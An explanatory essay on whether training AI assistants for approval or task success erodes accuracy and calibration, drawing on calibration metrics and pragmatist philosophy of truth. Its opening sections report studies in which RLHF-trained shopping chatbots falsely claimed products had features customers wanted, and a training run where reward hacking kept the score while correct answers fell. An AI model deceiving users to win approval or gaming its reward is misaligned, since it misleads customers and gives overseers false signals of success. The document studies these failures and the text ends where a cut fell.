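# Whether AI systems trained for approval or task success lose accuracy and calibration, and how feedback from the world limits the loss

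## What the question asks, and how accuracy and calibration are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train them in two broad stages, first to predict text and then to favour whichever of their own answers score well. The scores usually come from people's preferences or from a program that checks whether a task succeeded. Neither measures truth directly, so researchers have asked whether this training makes assistants less accurate or their stated confidence less reliable.

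An experiment with shopping chatbots illustrates the worry. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to advise a shop's customers, using ratings of how satisfied each customer was at the end of the chat. In one dialogue, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the full product table, which the customer can't see, and it presents two of the three televisions as 8K when neither is. A larger model simulated the customers who supplied the training ratings, but the researchers then recruited real people to use a chatbot trained this way. They gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 when the chat ended. The average fell to 2.65 after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%.

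When developers train an AI system for approval or task success, do its statements about the world become less accurate, less well calibrated or less connected to the facts as training and use continue? If so, how much of that loss can feedback from the world prevent? "Statements" here means answers, predictions, probabilities and anything else the system presents as its view of the world. We can judge whether these are right without deciding whether the system has beliefs in the full sense.

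### Where the scores come from

Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on this kind of training, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The output may be two more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in the training text tend to come in lists. Pretraining favours likely text, so it favours true sentences only as far as people write them. Developers then usually train the model on sample answers, which gets it to answer a question instead of continuing it.

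In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences to train a reward model, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert thinks RLHF mostly teaches style, along with preferences that people find hard to put into a rule.

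A reward model is a second network that stands in for the human raters, who could not possibly read every answer that training produces. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*. Raters see two answers and pick one, and developers fit the scores so that they predict the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have even odds of being preferred, and an answer one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. Training then raises the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the score only through the raters' choices. Raters often do prefer true answers, and the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits RLHF with significant gains in truthfulness. But a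 rater who cannot check the resolution of a television can only rely on what the chatbot says. This is one way training can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where the facts or good judgement do not support it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Flattery has no effect on the program, as Verma points out, but the program may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's own runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the designers meant the score to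 measure.

Contact with reality here means a signal that does not depend on what anyone wished to hear. The delivered television either has 8K resolution or does not, and a software test passes or fails regardless of what the programmer hoped. A rating at the end of the chat does not qualify, because the chatbot's own words have shaped the expectations behind it. The same customer's rating after delivery is a mixed case, because it is still an opinion, but seeing the product may have corrected it. Signals that depend on how things turned out are called outcome feedback. This feedback can be incomplete. In the shopping study, for example, people who bought nothing never found out whether they had passed up a suitable television.

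### What can be lost, and how quickly

Accuracy is how often a system's answers are right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 70% of the claims made at 70% confidence are true. A system's statements can also stop depending on the facts, so that it would have given the same answer had the facts been different. These three properties need separate names because they do not always change together.

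*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports another shopping experiment by the same researchers, with three equal groups of cases in which the chatbot's product table listed the desired feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. For products that had the feature, the open model Llama-3-8b correctly claimed it 87.5% of the time before RLHF and 97.8% afterwards. Anyone who tested only on those products would have reported a gain in accuracy. But false claims that the feature was there rose from 11.8% to 67.9% where it was absent, and from 20.9% to 84.5% where the table gave no information. The gain on products with the feature came from the model's greater tendency to claim the feature whatever the table showed. Averaged over the three groups, the share of right answers dropped from about 71% to 44%. Cramér's V, which measures the association between what the table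 showed and what the chatbot claimed on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

The period over which a loss is measured also matters. Within a single training run, further optimisation against the same score may move answers further from the facts. Over months, a company may update a deployed model several times, possibly with ratings that users gave to earlier versions. During a long conversation, the network itself does not change, but the transcript grows and each new answer builds on it. Drift here means a loss of accuracy, of calibration or of dependence on the facts over any of these periods. Evidence about one period is weak evidence about another. For example, a model that gives way to a user over fifty messages starts the next conversation fresh, unless its developer trains it on the transcript.

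### Scoring confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The verdict is often easy to get. The confidence is harder because a language model can express it in at least three ways: the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, a number in the text ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). A model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, and ordinary users see only the text.

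The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *Bₘ* is one of the *M* groups, acc is the share of right answers in the group and conf is the group's average confidence. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10.

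The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *q* and the result *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. For a claim whose true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, for an average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A forecast of 0.6 averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so a forecast above or below the true probability raises the expected score by the square of the difference.

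A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. Many rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the result, the average penalty in the same example would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

### Why calibration is not knowledge

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but tells us very little. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains exactly every other day, so a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated. They show that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score (the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it) and a refinement score (how mixed the weather was among days with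 the same forecast).

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% or 25% is badly calibrated but far more useful than the one who says 50% every day. A listener who noticed the pattern could correct the numbers and know each day whether it would rain, while the 50% forecasts are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which days will be wet.

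*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who picks the outcomes. A forecaster who may not randomise cannot guarantee calibration, because Nature can send rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster may randomise, some method brings stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as one likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

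A later review, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. Suppose Nature had to announce its random plan in advance. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain from the plan, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and end up nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every plan Nature might announce, then a single randomised method does well without any announcement. The forecaster can use this method without knowing anything about how the weather arises.

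It does need the past outcomes, though. The theorem shows that feedback from the world is enough to make a forecaster calibrated in the long run, even if the forecaster learns nothing about the causes of rain. So if outcome feedback improves a model's calibration, the model does not necessarily understand its subject better.

There is no easy way to repair the test, either. The 2011 review describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test always ends in finite time, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost sure to pass, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it too. Later work suggests that this may take an impractical amount of computation. Proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters, but a single score is hard to interpret on its own. The best expected Brier score on tosses of a fair coin is 0.25, but in the alternating weather a forecaster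 who misses the pattern and says 50% every day also scores 0.25. Comparisons between models, or between a model before and after training, therefore need to use the same questions.

Another weakness of ECE is that it can fall simply because accuracy has risen towards a fixed high confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a model that assigns the same confidence *q* to every answer. If the model's accuracy *a* is below *q*, its ECE is *q* − *a*, which shrinks as the model gets more questions right, even though its confidence stays at *q*.

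The results of Damani and colleagues show something very similar. They used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the trained model's stated confidence did not help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE and the Brier score both equalled the share of wrong answers, 0.37, as they would for a model that claimed near-certainty every time. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, no better than chance.

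Yang and colleagues found that the problem is widespread. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Under such controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did. A claim that training improved or damaged calibration is therefore much more useful when reported with accuracy and a measure of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

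Developers of most leading models don't publish even a raw calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did document how RLHF affected the model's calibration, but reports on later releases did not.

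## The pragmatist argument that beliefs which work are true

A score that doesn't measure truth might still favour true answers. If true beliefs are usually more useful than false ones, a process that rewards usefulness should produce mostly true beliefs. The idea comes from pragmatism, an American school of philosophy that explains beliefs by the difference they make to action. Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the doctrine in 1878, but few people noticed until William James took it up twenty years later, according to *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* (1914). John Dewey, the school's other main figure, came to prefer a different term to "truth".

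### What Peirce, James and Dewey held

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce describes a belief as a habit that makes a person ready to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Doubt is uncomfortable, and inquiry is the struggle to escape it. Peirce concludes that inquiry aims only at a settled opinion. A firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true, though we may imagine that we want a true one. He then asks which ways of settling opinion can last.

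One way to settle a belief is tenacity, which means holding on to what one already believes and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity tends to fail because people live among others who think differently, and they eventually realize that those opinions may be as good as their own. Under the method of authority, a state or church settles opinion for everyone, keeps people ignorant of alternatives and punishes dissent. This can work for centuries, but no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people learn that those in other countries and other ages believed something else.

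Peirce's a priori method is gentler, in that people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato, for example, supposed that the distances between the celestial spheres are proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce objects that this method makes inquiry something like taste, which follows fashion.

Peirce prefers science because it settles beliefs by "some external permanency", something on which our thinking has no effect. Science assumes that real things exist independently of our opinions and affect our senses by regular laws, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion. He adds that science is the only method that can be done wrongly. A scientist can follow rules that later investigation shows to be bad, but a state cannot fail a test that consists only of its own opinion.

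James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, accepts the dictionary definition that true ideas agree with reality, and asks what "agree" means. Our idea of a clock's face may copy the face, but most people's idea of the works inside copies very little. James answers that an idea agrees with something real if it guides us well in dealing with it. A starving person lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks of a house at the end of it. If the thought is true, it is useful because following the path leads the person to the house, which saves their life.

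Critics have often quoted James's remark that the true is only "the expedient in the way of our thinking". He immediately adds "in the long run and on the whole", because a belief that suits all our experience so far may not suit what comes next. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, was expedient for centuries, but James calls it false in the absolute sense.

James holds that a new theory has to fit both the truths we already hold and the new facts we observe, which leaves it very little room. We can choose by taste only when two theories fit equally well. He is often misread as letting people believe whatever pleases them, which he called an "impudent slander". The misreading has some basis, though, because he also calls truth a species of good. In *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, he even says that if true ideas did us no good and only false ones were useful, our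 duty would be to shun truth. He is describing an imaginary world, so he evidently thinks that truth is useful in ours.

In *Logic* (1938), Dewey describes inquiry as beginning when something upsets a settled way of life and ending, if it goes well, in a belief or assertion that restores order. He called the goal "warranted assertibility" instead of truth. The reference entry *Warranted Assertibility* explains that an assertion is warranted if its grounds (the evidence behind it) and its consequences (how reliably it guides people) justify it in the circumstances. According to *Dewey's Logic* (2022), Dewey treated propositions as proposals to try out and did not class them as true or false. A warranted assertion can therefore turn out to be mistaken. For example, a forecast of rain based on good evidence is warranted even if the day stays dry.

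### The argument in four steps

None of the three set out the argument from usefulness to truth in exactly this form, but most of the pieces are in Peirce and James:

1. Beliefs guide action.
2. Acting on true beliefs succeeds more often than acting on false ones.
3. A system keeps the beliefs that lead to success and drops the others.
4. So, over time, the beliefs it keeps are mostly true.

"True" has its ordinary meaning here. The argument does not define truth as usefulness, and step 4 is a prediction that could be wrong.

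Peirce's account of belief makes step 1 true almost by definition, but many beliefs go unused. James says that we keep a stock of truths in "cold-storage" until we need them, and that we accept most of them without checking. He compares them to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them, but insists that somebody somewhere must have checked directly, or the whole system collapses. A belief that nobody acts on has no chance to fail. Peirce gives the example of someone who expects to go to heaven. If death is the end, that person enjoys the belief and is never disappointed.

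AI assistants complicate step 1 because they often make statements that someone else acts on. In the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, a chatbot made a claim about a television and the customer acted on it. Under the usual method of training, the chatbot was scored before the customer received the television.

How much step 2 can achieve depends on the size of the difference in success. Suppose a system starts with equal numbers of true and false beliefs, and drops a belief the first time that acting on it fails. Let acting on a true belief succeed with probability *s*<sub>T</sub> and acting on a false one with probability *s*<sub>F</sub>. After *n* uses of each belief, the expected numbers left are in the ratio

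$$\frac{\text{true beliefs}}{\text{false beliefs}} = \left(\frac{s_T}{s_F}\right)^{n}$$

If true beliefs succeed 90% of the time and false ones 30%, about 96% of the remaining beliefs are true after three uses. If false beliefs instead succeed 80% of the time, only about 76% of the remaining beliefs are true after ten uses, and the system has discarded 65% of its true beliefs. If the two rates are equal, the share of true beliefs stays the same however long the system runs. If false beliefs succeed more often, they eventually make up nearly all of the beliefs that remain.

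Peirce himself doubted step 2 for some subjects. He thought natural selection might well produce sound reasoning about practical matters, but that on other subjects an animal could do better with a mind full of "pleasing and encouraging visions", whether or not they were true. Later researchers have studied this possibility with mathematical models.

Step 3 is also demanding, because the system has to find out that an action failed and identify which belief caused the failure. Peirce noticed that capable people make serious mistakes in fields where their results are not continually checked against experience. Even when the system learns that an action failed, it may drop a true belief and keep the false one that caused the failure, because most actions depend on many beliefs at once.

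### Russell's objections and James's reply

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the pragmatists had confused truth with a sign of truth. In *Philosophical Essays* (1910), he reduces their theory to a syllogism: beliefs that persist after someone doubts them are true, useful beliefs persist, and so useful beliefs are true. He replies that the persistence of useful beliefs shows only that people will go on *thinking* them true. The four-step argument avoids this mistake only if step 2 is right, because otherwise persistence is not evidence of truth.

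Russell illustrates the difference between a sign and a meaning with a library. If a book appears in the catalogue, it is probably on the shelves. But "the book is in the library" does not mean "the book is in the catalogue", since librarians lose some books and have yet to list others. The catalogue is a helpful sign because it is easier to consult than the shelves. Russell argues that usefulness, by contrast, is usually harder to establish than truth. We can look at the historical record to find out whether popes have always been infallible. But to find out whether belief in their infallibility has done good, we would have to trace all its effects, compare them with what would have happened otherwise, and agree on which effects are good.

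He also argued that a false belief can be useful. Believing that other people exist would work well and make us happier even if it were false, so on the pragmatist definition it would be "true" in a universe with only one person. Someone who fears being alone wants other people to exist, and hearing that the belief is useful is no comfort. Russell aimed this argument at usefulness as the *meaning* of truth. When he considered usefulness as a sign of truth, he granted that there seem to be few cases, if any, in which believing something false is clearly useful, but he objected that nobody had shown why truth and usefulness must go together. The only way to show that they do is to compare them in many cases where we already know what is true.

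That requirement also applies to AI. Researchers can learn whether people's approval is a good sign of accuracy only where they have the right answers from another source, as Liang and colleagues did with their product tables.

In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James replied that Russell had mistaken the role of good consequences. James held that they are our motive for holding beliefs and calling them true, whether or not we notice it. They are not usually the test we apply, nor what the belief is about. A speech can move its audience by its eloquence without being about eloquence. Similarly, the belief that other people exist is about people, and James says that if he has truly said that something exists, then it must exist. He also agreed with Russell that the good effects of a belief are usually very hard to verify.

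The reply deals well with the charge that pragmatists turn every belief into a belief about usefulness. It is less convincing on false beliefs, because James goes on to say that "true" always means true for some particular believer. His example is his own opinion that Shakespeare wrote Shakespeare's plays. He says a pragmatist who thinks Bacon wrote them should admit that this opinion is perfectly true *for James*, while still believing that Shakespeare did not write them. This is close to what Russell objected to. Russell never accepted that he had misread James, and in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) he still defended his paraphrase that a truth is "anything which it pays to believe". In James's relative sense, a false claim about a television might be true for a satisfied customer, at least until the television arrives, so that sense is of no use for measuring whether a chatbot has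 become less accurate.

Russell's most useful point here is perhaps that "working" has two senses. A scientific hypothesis works if all the consequences we can check are true. The law of gravitation works because the planets appear where it predicts, and it would still work if it depressed people and were of no use to sailors. Pragmatists also count the emotions a belief produces and the actions it prompts. They answered that scientific working is one kind of working, suited to calculating how the planets move. Russell accepted this, but argued that although an answer that serves the purpose of discovering the truth will be true, it does not follow that an answer serving some other purpose will be.

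### Success semantics

A later theory uses the success of actions to explain what beliefs mean. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, suggested it in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. We can treat this avoidance as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful exactly when they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990), where the truth condition of a belief (how the world must be for the belief to be true) is whatever guarantees the success of the actions the belief would lead to. An action succeeds if it satisfies the desire behind it. Peirce had come close to this in 1877, when he wrote that acting on a truth should carry us to the point we aim at.

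Suppose a thirsty walker sets off north because she believes there is a well there. Walking north will get her water if there is a well there, so that condition is the content of her belief. If the theory is right, it explains why step 2 of the argument should hold, since a belief's truth is the condition under which acting on it works.

But success does not guarantee that the beliefs behind it are true. The walker may find no well but come across a stream, and so get water by luck despite her false belief. Errors can also cancel out. She may believe that the well is 2,000 metres away when it is 1,600, and that her paces are a metre long when they are 80 centimetres. She counts out 2,000 paces and arrives exactly at the well, so both false beliefs look confirmed.

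Whyte's definition partly allows for this, because it covers all the actions a belief might lead to. If the walker tells a driver to go 2,000 metres north, the mistake becomes apparent. A harder problem is that almost no belief guarantees success by itself. Walking north gets her to the well only if she also knows which way north is and nothing blocks the path. The theory seems to need the condition that her other relevant beliefs are true, but then it relies on the notion of truth it is meant to explain. A defender can try to determine the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, but this makes the theory much harder to apply to any one of them.

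A learning system faces the same problem in practice. One success is evidence for all the beliefs the system acted on, including any false ones, so it has to use those beliefs in different combinations to tell the true ones from the false.

### Why truths serve more purposes

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave step 2 a more careful form in *Invariances* (2001). *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes his suggestion that truth resembles what John Rawls called a primary good, something that helps us almost whatever our purposes are. A false belief may serve one purpose well, but Nozick says its success is "not robust", because the belief is a poor basis for pursuing other goals in other situations. The false claim that a television has 8K resolution helps to make a customer happy at the end of a chat, but it doesn't help the customer choose a television or help anyone who later has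 to explain the picture.

Robust success is better evidence of truth than a single success, but it is not proof. Nozick points out that Newton's physics is false but still predicts well, because over a wide range its predictions nearly match those of relativity. Our present theories may also be false and work for the same reason. Wide success therefore supports the conclusion that a belief is roughly right for the range of uses people have tried.

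Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, uses the idea to criticise the way developers train language models. A model pretrained on a corpus that kept repeating that Berlin is the capital of France would learn to say so, whereas a person would first want to hear it from several independent sources. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by its invariance, meaning whether it holds up as circumstances change.

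A small statistical example in his paper shows why this matters. The task is to predict a quantity *Y* from one of its causes, *X*₁, and one of its effects, *X*₂:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } v, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The variance *v* differs between environments, and *X*₁ also has variance *v*. If *v* is 1, the best prediction is half of *X*₁ plus half of *X*₂. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for *X*₁ alone, so any training process that rewards accuracy in this environment will favour using the effect, *X*₂. Where *v* is 0.1, the same rule has an error of 0.275, compared with 0.1 for *X*₁ alone. In noisier environments the rule is still more accurate than *X*₁ alone. Where *v* is 4, for example, its error is 1.25, compared with 4. But the rule's weights are best only where *v* is 1, whereas the relation between *Y* and its cause is the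 same everywhere, and success in one environment could not have revealed this difference.

For language models, Lopez-Paz sketches a procedure in which the model answers a question from several perspectives, keeps what the answers have in common, and abstains if they share nothing. He recognises that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, so the procedure may reveal that an answer depends on the question's framing, but it cannot reveal errors that run through the whole training corpus. Detecting those errors requires other models, outside documents or experiments. Choosing which changes of circumstance should count is also difficult, and an earlier training method that Lopez-Paz helped develop from the same principle showed only limited advantages over ordinary training.

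### Success in the world, with an audience and on a test

The argument depends on what "success" means in step 3. Success in the world means that an action achieves its aim, as when the cow path leads to a house. Success with an audience means that people accept or like what they are told. Success on a test means passing a check that somebody designed. Step 2 is most plausible for success in the world, where the facts that make a belief true also help the action work. A false belief can still lead to success through luck, because errors cancel out, or because it is used in only a narrow range of situations, but more varied use should expose many such beliefs.

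A test, once written, has some of what Peirce called external permanency, but a person chose what it checks. Passing it is evidence of truth only to the extent that it checks what matters, as Verma's training run showed.

Success with an audience gives step 2 much less support. A true statement pleases people only if they can recognise it as true and want to hear it. Approval can also make a belief useful. *Philosophical Essays* quotes F. C. S. Schiller, a British ally of James, as observing that what works gains social recognition, but also that what gains social recognition works largely because it is recognised. Russell concluded that persecution could then make a doctrine true by making it useful to believe.

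Peirce's criticism of authority and of the a priori method applies to training on human ratings. Both methods make belief depend on what some people approve of or find agreeable, and he saw no reason why the results should match the facts. He also remarked that authority cannot fail its own test. Similarly, if human ratings are the only standard, the answer that raters prefer is correct by definition, even if it is a flattering falsehood.

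The same difficulty arises when an assistant stores notes about one user. Miteski (2026), in *Memory as Metabolism*, warns that keeping notes purely for their usefulness to that user creates a "satisfaction-chasing echo chamber". Miteski's design, which has no experimental results yet, would also protect notes that many other notes depend on. It would periodically suspend the most influential notes and check whether the system's answers got worse. This could remove a note if the answers were just as good without it, but a false note that keeps producing answers the user likes might well survive.

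Ratings do carry information about the world when the raters know the answer or have seen the result, as the television buyers had after delivery.

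## When payoffs favour false beliefs, and when many goals favour true ones

The pragmatist argument depends on the premise that acting on true beliefs succeeds more often than acting on false ones. This premise can be false even when feedback comes from the world rather than from anyone's approval, usually because some mistakes are much worse than others.

### When a false alarm pays

Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass, and one rustle in ten comes from a snake. Staying when there is a snake costs 100, fleeing when there is none costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of a snake, the expected costs are

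$$\text{stay: } 100p \qquad\qquad \text{flee: } 1-p$$

Fleeing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. When *p* is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 from fleeing and 10 from staying, so the walker should flee from every such rustle even though nine in ten are harmless.

An animal can flee at every rustle without holding a false belief, if it stores the probability of a snake separately from the harm each mistake would do. It can believe that the chance of a snake is 10% and still flee. But suppose a simpler animal can only register "snake" or "no snake", and always flees on "snake". Its one output serves as both a description of the grass and a choice of action. Selection by payoff will favour "snake" at every rustle, which is wrong nine times in ten. More experience will not correct the error, because "snake" will still have the better average payoff.

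Psychologists have used this reasoning to explain real biases. Johnson and colleagues (2013) point out that we sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks, which can be fatal. Error management theory generalises this. It predicts that where people had to judge under uncertainty, and one kind of error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, they will be biased towards the less harmful error. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the theory to judgements ranging from when an approaching object will arrive to how social situations will turn out.

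It is hard to show that the bias is in the belief. Under standard decision theory, the walker who flees at 10% is doing what someone with accurate beliefs should do, so fleeing alone is not evidence of a false belief. McKay and Efferson argue that the theory's new claim is that cautious behaviour can rest on beliefs that depart systematically from the evidence. They add that this claim requires assuming that something limits an animal's capacity to hold accurate probabilities. Without such a limit, the animal could keep the accurate belief and still act cautiously.

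The same doubt applies to an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which a contributor to the blog Leiter Reports (2019) cites. A prey animal survives more often because it perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would do just as well.

### A test for useful false beliefs

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, set three conditions for saying that evolution favoured a false belief. The belief must have been useful systematically, not by occasional luck. It must be a real belief, not just a policy of acting cautiously. And the belief itself must have been useful, rather than being a by-product of a useful but biased system.

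The snake example does badly on this test. If the walker flees while believing that the chance is 10%, there is no false belief to explain. The simpler animal arguably has a false belief, but each false alarm lowers its payoff by 1. The animal benefits from having a sensitive detector, and the false beliefs are a side effect.

McKay and Dennett considered a range of candidates for adaptive false beliefs and concluded that only positive illusions qualified. These are unrealistically favourable views of oneself and one's prospects. Such a belief might help directly, for instance by keeping someone going through a long illness, and a cautious policy could not easily replace it.

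The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions meet the conditions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that useful misbelief is common and that human belief systems rely on it heavily, but they called the case for positive illusions weak. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett replied that some critics were too attached to the view that false beliefs are harmful, while others found the opposite too obvious to need arguing. The dispute leaves few agreed examples of a false belief that is useful in itself, but it does not affect the weaker claim that payoffs can favour a *system* that produces many false outputs.

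### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators argue that evolution has shaped our senses to hide reality, roughly as icons on a computer desktop hide the machinery. Their main formal support is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017).

The theorem concerns organisms that compete for territories. Each territory is in a state that has a payoff. An organism observes the state only through one of a limited number of percepts, but it knows how states produce percepts, how common each state is and what its payoff is. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state behind each percept and chooses the territory where that state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each percept, weighted by their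 probabilities, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

In the researchers' example, there are three foods and two percepts:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Percept 1 most probably means food B, with a payoff of 4, and percept 2 most probably means food C, with a payoff of 3. Truth therefore chooses percept 1. But the average payoff is 5 for percept 1 and 6.6 for percept 2, because percept 2 more often means the very nourishing food A, so Fitness-only chooses percept 2 and does better.

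Fitness-only can never do worse on average, since it picks the highest average by definition. The theorem adds that, over all possible payoff functions and all possible frequencies of the states, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

where |*X*| is the number of percepts. The bound is 0.33 for four percepts, 0.78 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred.

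"All possible payoff functions" includes functions that jump wildly between neighbouring states, and the proof assumes no particular relation between payoffs and probabilities. Prakash and colleagues defend part of this by noting that payoffs often rise and then fall, since an animal can die from too little water or too much. But a payoff that rises and falls smoothly is still far from arbitrary. If similar states have similar payoffs and percepts are fairly precise, the most probable state is a good guide to the average payoff, and the two strategies will usually make the same choice.

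The names of the strategies are also misleading. To compute its averages, Fitness-only needs the probability of every state given every percept. It combines these probabilities with the payoffs, just like the walker who believes there is a 10% chance of a snake and flees. Truth keeps only the single most probable state, so on hearing the rustle it would conclude "no snake" and stay. The theorem shows that one best guess is a worse basis for action than a full set of probabilities, and the winning strategy uses more information about the world than the losing one.

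This matters when payoffs change. Prakash and colleagues answer that their theorem still applies, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. That is correct, but only because Fitness-only can recalculate average payoffs. If food A loses all its value, the average payoff falls to about 3.5 for percept 1 and 2.6 for percept 2, so percept 1 is now the better choice. An organism that had stored only "percept 2 is better" would keep choosing percept 2.

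Prakash and colleagues would deny that their winning strategy sees the truth. They gave both strategies probabilities over real states to compare them, and they think actual perception takes place in a space of representations that may not resemble the world at all. The theorem does not prove this claim about perception, because its winning strategy works with the real states.

### One perception for several purposes

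Hoffman's group also ran simulations in which perception evolves, and two replies use the same kind of model. In these models, a perceptual system sorts a measurable quantity, such as the colour of a banana, into a few signals. It counts as truthful if a higher signal always means a higher value, which is a modest standard because only the order has to be preserved.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) first reproduces Hoffman's result. An agent perceives each of three items as one of four ranked signals and picks the item with the highest signal. When the payoff peaks in the middle of the scale, as with a banana that goes from green to yellow to black, the best system whose signals preserve the order of the scale gets an average payoff of 0.48. The best system of any kind gets 0.67 by giving unripe and rotten bananas the same signal.

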